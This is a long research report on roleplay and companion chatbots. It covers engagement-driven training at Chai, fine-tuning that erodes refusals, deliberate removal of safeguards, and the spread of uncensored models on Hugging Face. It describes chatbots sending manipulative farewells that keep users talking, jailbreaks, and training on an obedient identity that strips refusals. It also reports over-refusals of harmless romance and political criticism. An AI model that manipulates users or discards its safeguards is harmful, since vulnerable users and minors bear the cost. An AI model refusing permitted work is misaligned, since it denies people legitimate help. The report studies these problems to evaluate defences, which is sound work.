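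In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method at tasks such as summarising and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler and more stable to train, which makes it attractive to small teams.

The DPO loss does not depend on why one reply was preferred to another. Chai's button for another reply could supply suitable pairs with little extra effort, because the user discards one reply to a message and keeps the next. Irvine and colleagues did not try this, but the company has since adopted DPO. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists it among the algorithms the company works with and names engagement and monetisation as the metrics that better AI improves.

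It matters for safety whether the preference is stored in the model's weights or in a separate scorer. If a company uses DPO on pairs in which the rejected reply suggested taking a break, the chatbot will write fewer such replies in the first place, and switching off a scorer will not bring them back. If the company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the preference too, and reversing it takes further training.

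### Whether engagement measures what users want

Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot built for fun should be judged on whether people enjoy it, and that people who enjoy it will talk for longer and come back. This argument has considerable merit. Adults can choose how to spend their evenings, and people don't usually think less of a novel because it keeps readers up late. Behaviour may also measure enjoyment more accurately than ratings, since many users give four stars by default.

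But people also keep talking for other reasons. If a user writes back to object to an unwanted sexual message, the first of Chai's labels counts the unwanted message as a success.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's reply to a farewell can keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults in the United States chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five messages meant to keep them in the chat. After the plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After a message about wanting to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

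Participants also rated their feelings. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five attempts, but enjoyment explained neither. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A scorer trained on Chai's first label would have learned to favour these manipulative replies.

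The setting was artificial, since the participants were paid, had only just met Jessie and said goodbye because the software told them to. But the same study found similar replies in real apps. The researchers had another AI model play the user in 200 brief chats on each of six apps, ending each chat with a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with PolyBuzz the highest at 59%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

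Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%. Chai is also the company that published its engagement training, so this result does not fit the idea that such training by itself produces clinging characters. The audit could not establish whether the behaviour came from the training, the company's instructions or how a character's creator wrote the card.

Retention looks like a fairer goal than conversation length. In the last of the Harvard-led experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that trains for retention therefore has a commercial reason to avoid begging and threats, but less reason to avoid a mild hook that makes people curious.

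A person may return out of habit or dependence, and retention counts them the same as someone who enjoyed the chat. Companies can also prompt people to return. Chai's characters may message offline users and ask them to come back and chat, according to *Chai AI*, a guide to the app by the Australian regulator eSafety.

### Chai's safety position

Chai has argued since 2023 that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, gave groups of new users five versions of the chatbot. Chai lets users rewrite the chatbot's replies, and some versions learned from these rewrites. An automatic classifier estimated how safe each version's replies were.

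| Version of the chatbot | Safety score | Retention at day 30, against the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fiction | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer fiction | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| The same, plus users' rewrites that passed a safety check | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| The same, plus all users' rewrites | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| As in the row above, with a filter on the replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

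The last two rows are the best evidence for Chai's view. Both use the same trained model, and adding the filter improved safety and retention. But the third and fourth rows are evidence against it. When Chai kept unsafe rewrites out of the training data, the chatbot became much safer, but fewer people came back to it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this result and conclude that retention is highest with a moderate amount of safety. A company that follows that advice stops adding safeguards once they begin to drive users away.

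I would not lean heavily on either comparison.

The paper gives no margins of error, and the differences of about 7 percentage points are not much larger than the uncertainty in Irvine and colleagues' similar tests. The check on rewrites removed whatever OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, so it treated lawful sexual content the same as hate speech and sexual content about minors.

Two months later, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) described Chai's wider precautions. According to the paper, the company runs thousands of logged conversations through each new character and rejects the character if a classifier finds its replies unsafe. Chai also stores every conversation and reviews some of them, which helps it find problems but gives users less privacy than a self-hosted model would.

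Chai measured progress by the share of words in each day's conversations that appeared on a list of terms for sex, violence, self-harm and hate. The share fell after major updates, and Chai concluded that its model was safe to deploy. But the share is a poor measure of the harms in dispute here, because an explicit scene between consenting adults raises it and a character can beg a lonely user not to log off without using any listed words.

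In April 2025, US senators wrote to Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, to ask how the company was protecting the mental health of minors. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2025), cites reports of self-harm linked to companion apps in general. Chai continued to advertise how long people used its app, saying in a June press release on PRUnderground (2025) that its users spent 196% more time in its mobile app than ChatGPT's users spent in theirs.

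By July 2026 the company had more than $100 million in yearly revenue and about 15 staff, according to PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), another company press release. Chai's app was then going through Apple's App Store review. Beauchamp called the new version the safest yet and said that staff try to break the safety system to find its weak points, but the release contains no figures that would let an outsider check these claims.

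Meta has used similar signals on a much larger scale, but with more human judgement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all built from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. One of Meta's scoring models predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes. Meta used it to help choose training examples, but found user signals noisy and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. It then tuned the chat models with DPO and reinforcement learning. In week-long live tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, with the amount of use rising by up to 19.4%.

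Meta also asked its annotators whether each reply was a "false refusal", meaning that the character had declined something it should have accepted. This allowed annotators to judge that a refusal was right. Chai's labels record only what the user did next, so they include no such judgement. Using annotators doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because Meta asked them to rank replies by how engaging they were.

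Heavy users can also include people who should not be on the app, such as children. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store worldwide. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) puts its audience at 11 million people a month. Company documents reportedly showed that users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them, according to *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (IANS, 2026). Both app stores listed Talkie as suitable only for adults, yet thousands of children had reportedly used it. A scorer trained on how long people keep talking would learn from those children's conversations as well as from adults'.

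## Ninety-five role-trained models: what fine-tuning does to safety

PygmalionAI and Chai started from GPT-J, which had not been trained to refuse requests. Many newer open-weight models do refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning one for roleplay may unintentionally weaken those refusals. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Beware of Your Po!* by fine-tuning 95 copies of Meta's chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct, each for a different character. Po is the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, and in the paper's opening example, a model trained to talk like him uses his playful tone to justify a harmful act.

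The training data came from RoleBench, a general roleplay collection of 168,093 samples. Each sample pairs an everyday instruction or a question about a character's life with an answer in that character's voice. After training, the models' answers on RoleBench overlapped more with the reference answers, and the average score rose from 19.6 to 27.3 out of 100.

To measure safety, the researchers gave the models the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply explicitly rejected the request. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, while the role-trained models refused 74.8% on average. The original therefore did not refuse about 8 requests, compared with about 131 for a typical role-trained model. The paper reports a 24% decline, which is relative to the original model's refusal rate; the drop is 23.7 percentage points.

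Zhao and colleagues then trained ten of the characters on three base models and added two more sets of harmful requests. When they trained all the weights, average refusals fell by 22 points for Llama 3, 13 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 7 for Google's Gemma 2. The same data can therefore weaken refusals much more in one base model than in another. None of the three has more than 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

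They also tried five jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a request to get past refusals. Llama's resistance dropped from 79% to 46%, but Qwen's and Gemma's rose slightly. The researchers suspect that roleplay training made the models worse at understanding requests hidden in ciphers or computer code. If so, part of the apparent gain in safety came from a loss of ability.

### Villains refused least

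The comparison of character traits covers only the ten characters. Zhao and colleagues classed four as mostly positive, four as mostly negative and two as too complex to place. The model trained as Queen Catherine still refused 94% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 89%. The model trained as Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 45%, and the one trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 24%.

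One likely reason is style. The researchers read Gaston's training examples and found that the ones their method had marked as risky were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. Hawking's risky examples were the ones that sounded least like him, so the examples that best taught a model to play him were also the safer ones.

A model playing a queen or a physicist can also refuse a request in character, while it is hard to think of a reason Freddy Krueger would refuse. For example, a model trained to play Stephen Hawking with one of the study's other methods answered a question about ammunition by saying that, as a physicist, he knew nothing about firearms, and that making some of them was illegal.

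*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) describes the same conflict in models known for strong safety training. These models, especially the Claude family, played villains poorly and tended to replace clever manipulation with crude aggression. GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the test, ranked only tenth as a general chatbot.

These results bear on Anthropic's comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Models trained to play villains also complied with harmful requests that had nothing to do with their stories, so the training affected more than their role-play.

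The gap may be smaller than it looks, though. GPT-4o judged only whether a reply explicitly rejected the request, so a reply could count as a failure without being any help to someone planning harm. Asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the role-trained Gaston jeered and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston. The reply is ugly and useless to somebody in danger, but it doesn't help anyone poison their mother. Villain training produces a lot of jeering, so some of the failures behind Krueger's 24% were probably of this kind. It is unclear how many, because the study covered only ten characters and didn't count such replies separately.

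### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Researchers knew that fine-tuning could make a model less safe before anyone measured this for roleplay. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might have worked against it.

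Fine-tuning rewards only what is in the examples. Suppose a trainer wants a model to play Ansel, the lighthouse keeper, and collects a thousand exchanges in which Ansel answers every question visitors ask about nets, storms and lamp oil. Training makes the model more likely to open its replies to visitors gruffly and in character, and some of that change spreads to messages the trainer never thought of. If no example shows Ansel declining something, nothing in the training preserves the model's old refusals.

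Refusals are also closely tied to an assistant's voice. They often begin with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", and roleplay training makes such openings less likely. Because each token depends on those before it, a reply that opens in Ansel's voice is less likely to become a refusal.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the success rate of harmful requests rose from nearly zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Giving the altered model a fixed refusal-style opening cut the success rate by 50% without changing the weights.

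Guo and colleagues also examined how a reply forms as text passes through the network's layers. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. They swapped internal states between the safe and fine-tuned models and found that the last layers determined which signal prevailed. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, which suggests that the fine-tuned model could still recognize harm.

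Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the forgetting explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the original model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models.

At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last point before the reply, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused. So the weakened models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but were less likely to refuse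 the harmful ones.

Cao and colleagues note that a probe can show that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it. The probe was also less reliable on requests from sources it had not seen, where versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Still, their result and Guo's support the same conclusion using different methods.

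The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Among seven of the models, 54 of 63 light fine-tunes on general instructions or coding requests weakened refusals. Fine-tuning on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. The study didn't include roleplay, but roleplay data looks much more like the general instruction and coding data because it contains free-flowing replies to all sorts of requests.

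Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training teaches models to react to particular cues in a request, some of which are harmless. This would help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused even an innocent date in Lai's test. It also suggests that a harmful request phrased as a line in a story may contain fewer of the cues that normally trigger a refusal.

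Roleplay training doesn't have to reduce safety. The *KuaiRP* models, which a games lab at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained to play characters from a novel, became better at refusing. In the lab's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on adversarial requests rose from 42 to 74 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning. According to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, the simulated players in its training conversations sometimes made such requests, so the model saw how a character responds to them.

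Those responses came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the four models that Lai compared. A model trained on a cautious model's roleplay learns its caution too. A trainer who wants erotic roleplay would probably use responses from a different model, and might not notice what other safety behavior had been lost.

### Training a character without losing the refusals

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, or SaRFT. It first looks for the training examples most likely to weaken refusals. To do this, the researchers use prompts to create two temporary versions of the original model, one playing the character and one playing the character with instructions to behave unsafely. Each example consists of a request x and an answer y, and gets two scores:

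$$s_{\text{role}} = \log \frac{P_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log \frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

P_0 is the probability the original model gives the answer, and the other two are the probabilities from the temporary versions. The scores are the same log-ratios used in direct preference optimisation. SaRFT marks an example as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Because P_0 appears in both scores, the comparison depends only on which temporary version is more likely to write the answer. The method marked about 40% of the examples for Gaston and for Freddy Krueger, but only 20% for Hawking.

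The trainer doesn't throw the risky examples away. The model still learns from them, but with a penalty for drifting from the original:

$$L = L_{\text{role}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

L_role is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on all the examples. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions on the risky examples have moved from the original model's, and λ is the weight given to L_KL. The researchers chose λ separately for each character and base model, which would be a lot of work for a site with thousands of characters.

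The table shows averages over the ten characters. "Light" training, known as LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

| Base model | Training | Refusals, original | Refusals, ordinary role training | Refusals, SaRFT | Role quality, ordinary | Role quality, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Full | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Light | 95.1% | 83.3% | 93.6% | 27.6 | 26.4 |
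| Qwen2.5 7B | Full | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Light | 94.3% | 83.0% | 92.9% | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Full | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Light | 98.1% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 29.4 | 28.0 |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in every case. With full training, it barely reduced role quality. With light training, it lost between a seventh and a fifth of the improvement in role quality from ordinary role training. The loss for players could be larger, because the role score measures overlap with a reference answer, not how enjoyable a character is to talk to.

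The penalty seems to account for most of the improvement, although the paper presents the selection of risky examples as essential. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen examples raised Llama's refusals from 73% to 83%, and selecting risky ones added another four points. A hobbyist could therefore get much of the benefit by using the penalty with random examples.

Other remedies did worse on either safety or role quality. A method that steers the model away from unsafe words as it writes restored the refusal rate to 94%, but lost more than half of the improvement in role quality. Mixing refusals into the training data is easier, but Qi and colleagues found that it helped only partly. For GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Alpaca, the share of worst-rated replies fell from 32% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

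### When the loss is deliberate

All of these remedies assume that the trainer wants to keep the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) classifies tampering by intent. It is accidental when a developer adapts a model for some ordinary purpose and safety erodes as a side effect, and malicious when the aim is to make the model behave harmfully or without restrictions. Someone who removes refusals to write lawful erotica fits the second definition only because it includes "unrestricted" behaviour, and "deliberate" seems a fairer word than "malicious" for what that person is doing.

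Fine-tuning meant to remove a model's safeguards weakens them much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. When Qi and colleagues trained models on 100 openly harmful examples, 80% of Llama 2's replies and 92% of GPT-3.5's got the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 16% and 32% after training on the Alpaca dataset. People can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, without further training.

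A trainer's intent isn't always visible in the training data. Qi and colleagues also wrote a small set of conversations that gave the model a new, obedient identity. None contained anything harmful and no moderation tool flagged them, yet training on them removed most of the refusals in both models. This should also worry well-meaning roleplay trainers, because they too give models new identities, and a devoted or submissive character may teach obedience more generally.

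Whether refusals were lost by accident or on purpose matters most for deciding who can fix the problem. A trainer who weakened them by accident will probably want to know, and can test and repair the model. If the trainer removed them on purpose, the only protections left are those the original developer built in before releasing the weights and any filters that a service later puts around the model.

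### What developers can do before release

Filtering the training data has worked best against deliberate tampering, though mainly for removing whole fields of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of the pre-training documents to keep a model from learning about biological threats, deliberately erring on the side of removing too much. Casper and colleagues report that this kind of protection can survive thousands of further training steps, or updates to the weights. Refusals are easier to remove. The studies by Cao and Guo suggest that fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing without erasing the knowledge it had been withholding.

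Developers have also tried to make safeguards harder to train away. Casper and colleagues say that inventors of these defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but that the best methods have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some methods try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous material, but Tse and colleagues note that these have turned out to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

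Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection of this kind. Every one of them could lose its safeguards while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge.

That is a bad result for anyone hoping to stop a determined person. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging version of each attack. A defence that fails under those conditions might still usefully protect a hobbyist who only wants a better roleplay character. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) takes an approach that might suit roleplay, training a safety-minded role into the weights so that the model's default character includes reasons to refuse. It is unclear whether that character would survive retraining on a role such as Freddy Krueger.

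Third, a developer can fine-tune the model as its users are likely to, and measure what happens before releasing it. This is rare. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. For a model that people will obviously use for roleplay, a sensible test would include several characters, including at least one villain. It would also need repeated runs, because Cao and colleagues found that the same model and data could produce compliance rates up to 26 points apart by chance.

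The probe could make such testing take less computation. It is read just before the reply begins, and it ranks altered versions of a model by how much their refusals have weakened, without generating any answers. A platform that hosts thousands of altered models could use this ranking to decide which to examine first. The probe can't estimate how often a model will comply, and its levels aren't comparable between base models.

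### What these tests show about sexual content

Most of this evidence concerns crime, weapons and similar hazards. Zhao and colleagues report one refusal rate for each set of requests, with no separate figure for sexual ones. Qi and colleagues compared categories and found that fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened safety most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. None of these categories is sexual, but the pattern might be quite different after training on erotica.

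The KuaiRP report gives a separate score for sexual requests, which rose from 95 to 98 after role training. That left little room to improve, and the training data was not erotic. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test on sexually explicit material, but its instructions for writing prompts ruled out fictional and narrative ones, which excludes most roleplay. Lai used roleplay, but on four unmodified commercial models.

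None of these studies measures whether a model trained on lawful erotic fiction still refuses sexual material about minors, which matters most for adult roleplay. An overall refusal rate doesn't measure this either. If a model's refusal rate drops from 98% to 75%, the lost refusals might all be for scenes between adults, which the trainer wanted to allow, or they might include requests that no one should fulfil. A useful test would score the two kinds of request separately and count refusing a lawful scene as an error too.

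Checking that the training data contains no abuse material also doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it. A language model learns patterns that it can combine, so a model trained on texts about lighthouses and texts about Mars can describe a lighthouse on Mars. The same ability would explain eSafety's warning about models trained on adult pornography and innocent images of children, and the risk probably extends to written fiction.

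Casper and colleagues cite research showing that models can piece together general knowledge from scattered parts of their training data, and they list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. To rule out sexual fiction about children by filtering alone, a developer would have to remove every mention of either sex or children from the training data, and the resulting model would be a poor tool for novelists, parents, doctors and teachers.

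## Hugging Face: how uncensored models are copied and used

Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing uncensored models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counted 8,608 repositories of them there (folders of files, each with its own web page) in September 2025, when the site held over two million models of all kinds. A later census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

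10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, that tend to mark uncensored models, and went through everything that 15 known prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 repositories and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them.

| GPT-5's label | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copy | 8,164 |
| Merge of an uncensored model with others | 547 |
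| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False match | 5,367 |

At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three does this through a semi-automated service that takes requests from the public. Only 24% of the people who make uncensored models also repackage any.

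Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a new program automated the work. After that, they published about 338 a month.

Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Roleplay models would be easy to mislabel. PygmalionAI's first model had no refusals to remove, but GPT-5 could have counted a similar model as an original if its page advertised it as uncensored. For 21% of the originals, the repository's data contained no sign of how anyone had altered the model.

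### Why copies outlast the original

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops can handle. Only one person has to do this and upload the smaller file.

The compressed file is a complete set of weights and runs without the original. Compression also doesn't restore the missing refusals. The second most compliant of the 20 altered models that Sokhansanj tested was a copy compressed to 5 bits.

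If Hugging Face deletes an original model, the copies remain because they belong to other accounts. Some are on platforms that Hugging Face does not control.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The remaining originals average fewer than two copies each, and some may have none. Two compressed versions in the same account also count as two copies, although closing that account would remove both.

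10a Labs concludes that deleting originals does little to reduce supply, and that action against a few repackagers would affect many more files. One of the three largest repackaging accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since the census, along with its 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says the models still circulate in other copies but does not give a number.

Closing such accounts would also affect people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. Another of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, for people who want to run them at home. Much of the work is automated, so somebody else could take it over.

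The census counts files, so it doesn't show which ones people use. The models in Sokhansanj's data were downloaded 43 million times in total, slightly more than the 38 million downloads of a single popular unaltered model. Models from the five biggest accounts received 61% of the 43 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one person may download a model several times, and one company may download it once and serve thousands of people.

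Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up nearly half of the repositories but only 10% of tracked downloads. The 10% figure is probably too low, because the study treated a model as uncompressed if its page had no compression label, and a single account that 10a Labs identifies as a repackager received more than a fifth of all downloads. If the figure were accurate, the copies would be much less important than 10a Labs suggests.

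### What the altered models will do

Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unaltered models with 19.2%. An earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs quotes the 74.1% figure.

The two versions used different language models to grade the answers. Sokhansanj checked both graders against 300 answers graded by hand. On whether a model had complied, the first grader agreed with the hand grades 89% of the time, while GPT-5, which graded the final version, agreed 99.7% of the time, so the later figures are better. 10a Labs should also have tested its own classifier, because one language model can be much less reliable than another at the same job.

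The sample is a bigger problem than the grading. Sokhansanj chose models partly for being large and recent, but the most common size in the dataset was about 8 billion parameters. The full count of 8,608 may also include models trained to play characters without any intent to remove refusals, because "roleplay" was one of the search terms.

Some of the prompts were unsafe only under particular countries' rules, such as China's rules on "social stability", and even unaltered models often answered those. None of the prompt categories concerned sexual content, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how these models handle erotic requests. It is better evidence about crime, where compliance with prompts for harmful instructions, including help with phishing, rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

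### How much of this is adult roleplay

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications built to use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 76 were for sexual roleplay and 16 for sexual storytelling, together 5.6% of the total. General chatbots accounted for 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software for 16% each. The roleplay and storytelling projects had an average of 3.7 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", so most are probably small personal projects.

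Much private use doesn't appear in public code, however. Someone who wants to chat with a character at home doesn't need a special application, because a general chatbot can read a character card. Companies don't have to publish their code either. One commercial service commissioned its own uncensored model, which hobbyists then repackaged 73 times. The service also sells access to an uncensored model for roleplay.

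10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. That class covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include erotica. The dataset has too few cybersecurity tools and malware generators to account for all 411 malicious applications, so at least 145 must be something else. 10a Labs classed the other 75% as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications.

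Traffic data suggests that roleplay is much more common than the GitHub figures imply. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The team works for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming 15–20%.

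A Google text classifier labelled 15.4% of roleplay tokens as adult across open and closed models combined. If the share was the same for open-weight models alone, adult roleplay made up about 8% of their traffic.

This estimate may well be too low. The classifier processed only a 0.25% sample, drawn from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices, and people with sexual chats have more reason to refuse. Its input also covered only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In roleplay, that text often comes from the character card, so a story that turns sexual after ten messages could be classified as an ordinary game. The data also leaves out everyone who self-hosts.

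Tokens, on the other hand, exaggerate the number of people involved. Because chat software resends the whole conversation for every reply, a chat of 50 exchanges at 200 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens of text, but OpenRouter counts about 255,000. A few devoted roleplayers can therefore generate as much traffic as a crowd of people asking single questions. (Programmers also send very long prompts, so this doesn't explain why roleplay is ahead of programming.)

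Most of this roleplay probably didn't depend on uncensored models. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Closed models handled about 42% of roleplay traffic late that year, down from about 70% in May. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for roleplay because these models are less restricted, but did not test this against other explanations, such as price.

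### What platforms and developers can do

Hugging Face has no general ban on adult fiction. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes the relevant part of Hugging Face's content policy in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The policy prohibits "any sexual Content involving minors", as well as sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent. These rules don't forbid a model for lawful erotica about invented adults, or the removal of a model's refusals. But ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can also decide case by case to restrict content that doesn't clearly break a listed rule.

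Another clause in the policy could matter more for uncensored models. It requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the clause from a copy of the policy captured in August 2026 and lists it under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

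Anyone who uploads a model with no refusals left would find it hard to show that they had met this requirement. The clause doesn't specify which steps are appropriate, but an obvious one would be to test whether the model still refuses sexual requests about minors and to publish the result.

Enforcement depends heavily on users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The company wrote in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it prefers users and repository owners to settle disputes themselves and intervenes only when necessary. This may work well for complaints about bias or poor documentation, but it is much less suitable for people who find sexual material about themselves, because they must complain where the uploader can see it.

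When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face has several options short of removing it. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists showing the model less prominently and asking the owner to control access to it or make it private. The current policy also allows Hugging Face to suspend or close accounts.

Repository owners can add a "Not For All Audiences" label, which shows visitors a warning before they see the page. The warning helps people avoid unwanted sexual content, but a child can click through it as easily as an adult can.

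A developer can also gate a model, so that people have to request access before downloading it. But Sokhansanj points out that copies in other accounts don't necessarily require the same login. Gating therefore has the same weakness as deletion, because one approved user can publish a copy that anyone can download.

Unlike a download gate, a licence can legally bind people who use a copy of a model. Hugging Face promotes responsible AI licences, which let people use and alter a model but prohibit certain harmful uses. A developer is unlikely to find out if someone breaks the terms on a home computer. Licences are more useful against companies that sell access to a model, because they have public websites and stand to lose customers and money.

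GitHub's written rules go further, banning graphic sexual content, including text, that has little purpose beyond "an erotic or shocking response". Its separate rules for AI projects are narrower. They cover sexual material involving minors and nonconsensual explicit media of people, and GitHub judges each project in context. The 92 applications that 10a Labs found are mainly code and contain little or no erotica, which may be why GitHub still hosted them.

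The evidence that Hugging Face enforces its rules unevenly comes from image models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes users uploading models to Hugging Face after another platform had deleted them. Volunteers had built an index linking deleted models to their copies. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

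These models broke an explicit rule about consent, and their results were easy to recognise. A text model that will write almost anything is harder to judge, because its page may contain nothing unlawful and the harm depends on what people ask it for in private.

### Who should decide what a model refuses

Defenders of open models object to a few companies deciding what everyone else may write. The blocked romance scenes in Lai's test are a mild example. Hugging Face argues in its newsletter that open development "decentralizes power" and lets people build AI that reflects their own needs and values.

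There is also a more serious, political reason to remove a model's refusals. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial language models to write criticism of political leaders and governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive government or its leader, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*. Claude, for example, declined to make a pamphlet criticising China's leader. Removing that refusal restores a freedom that many countries protect by law.

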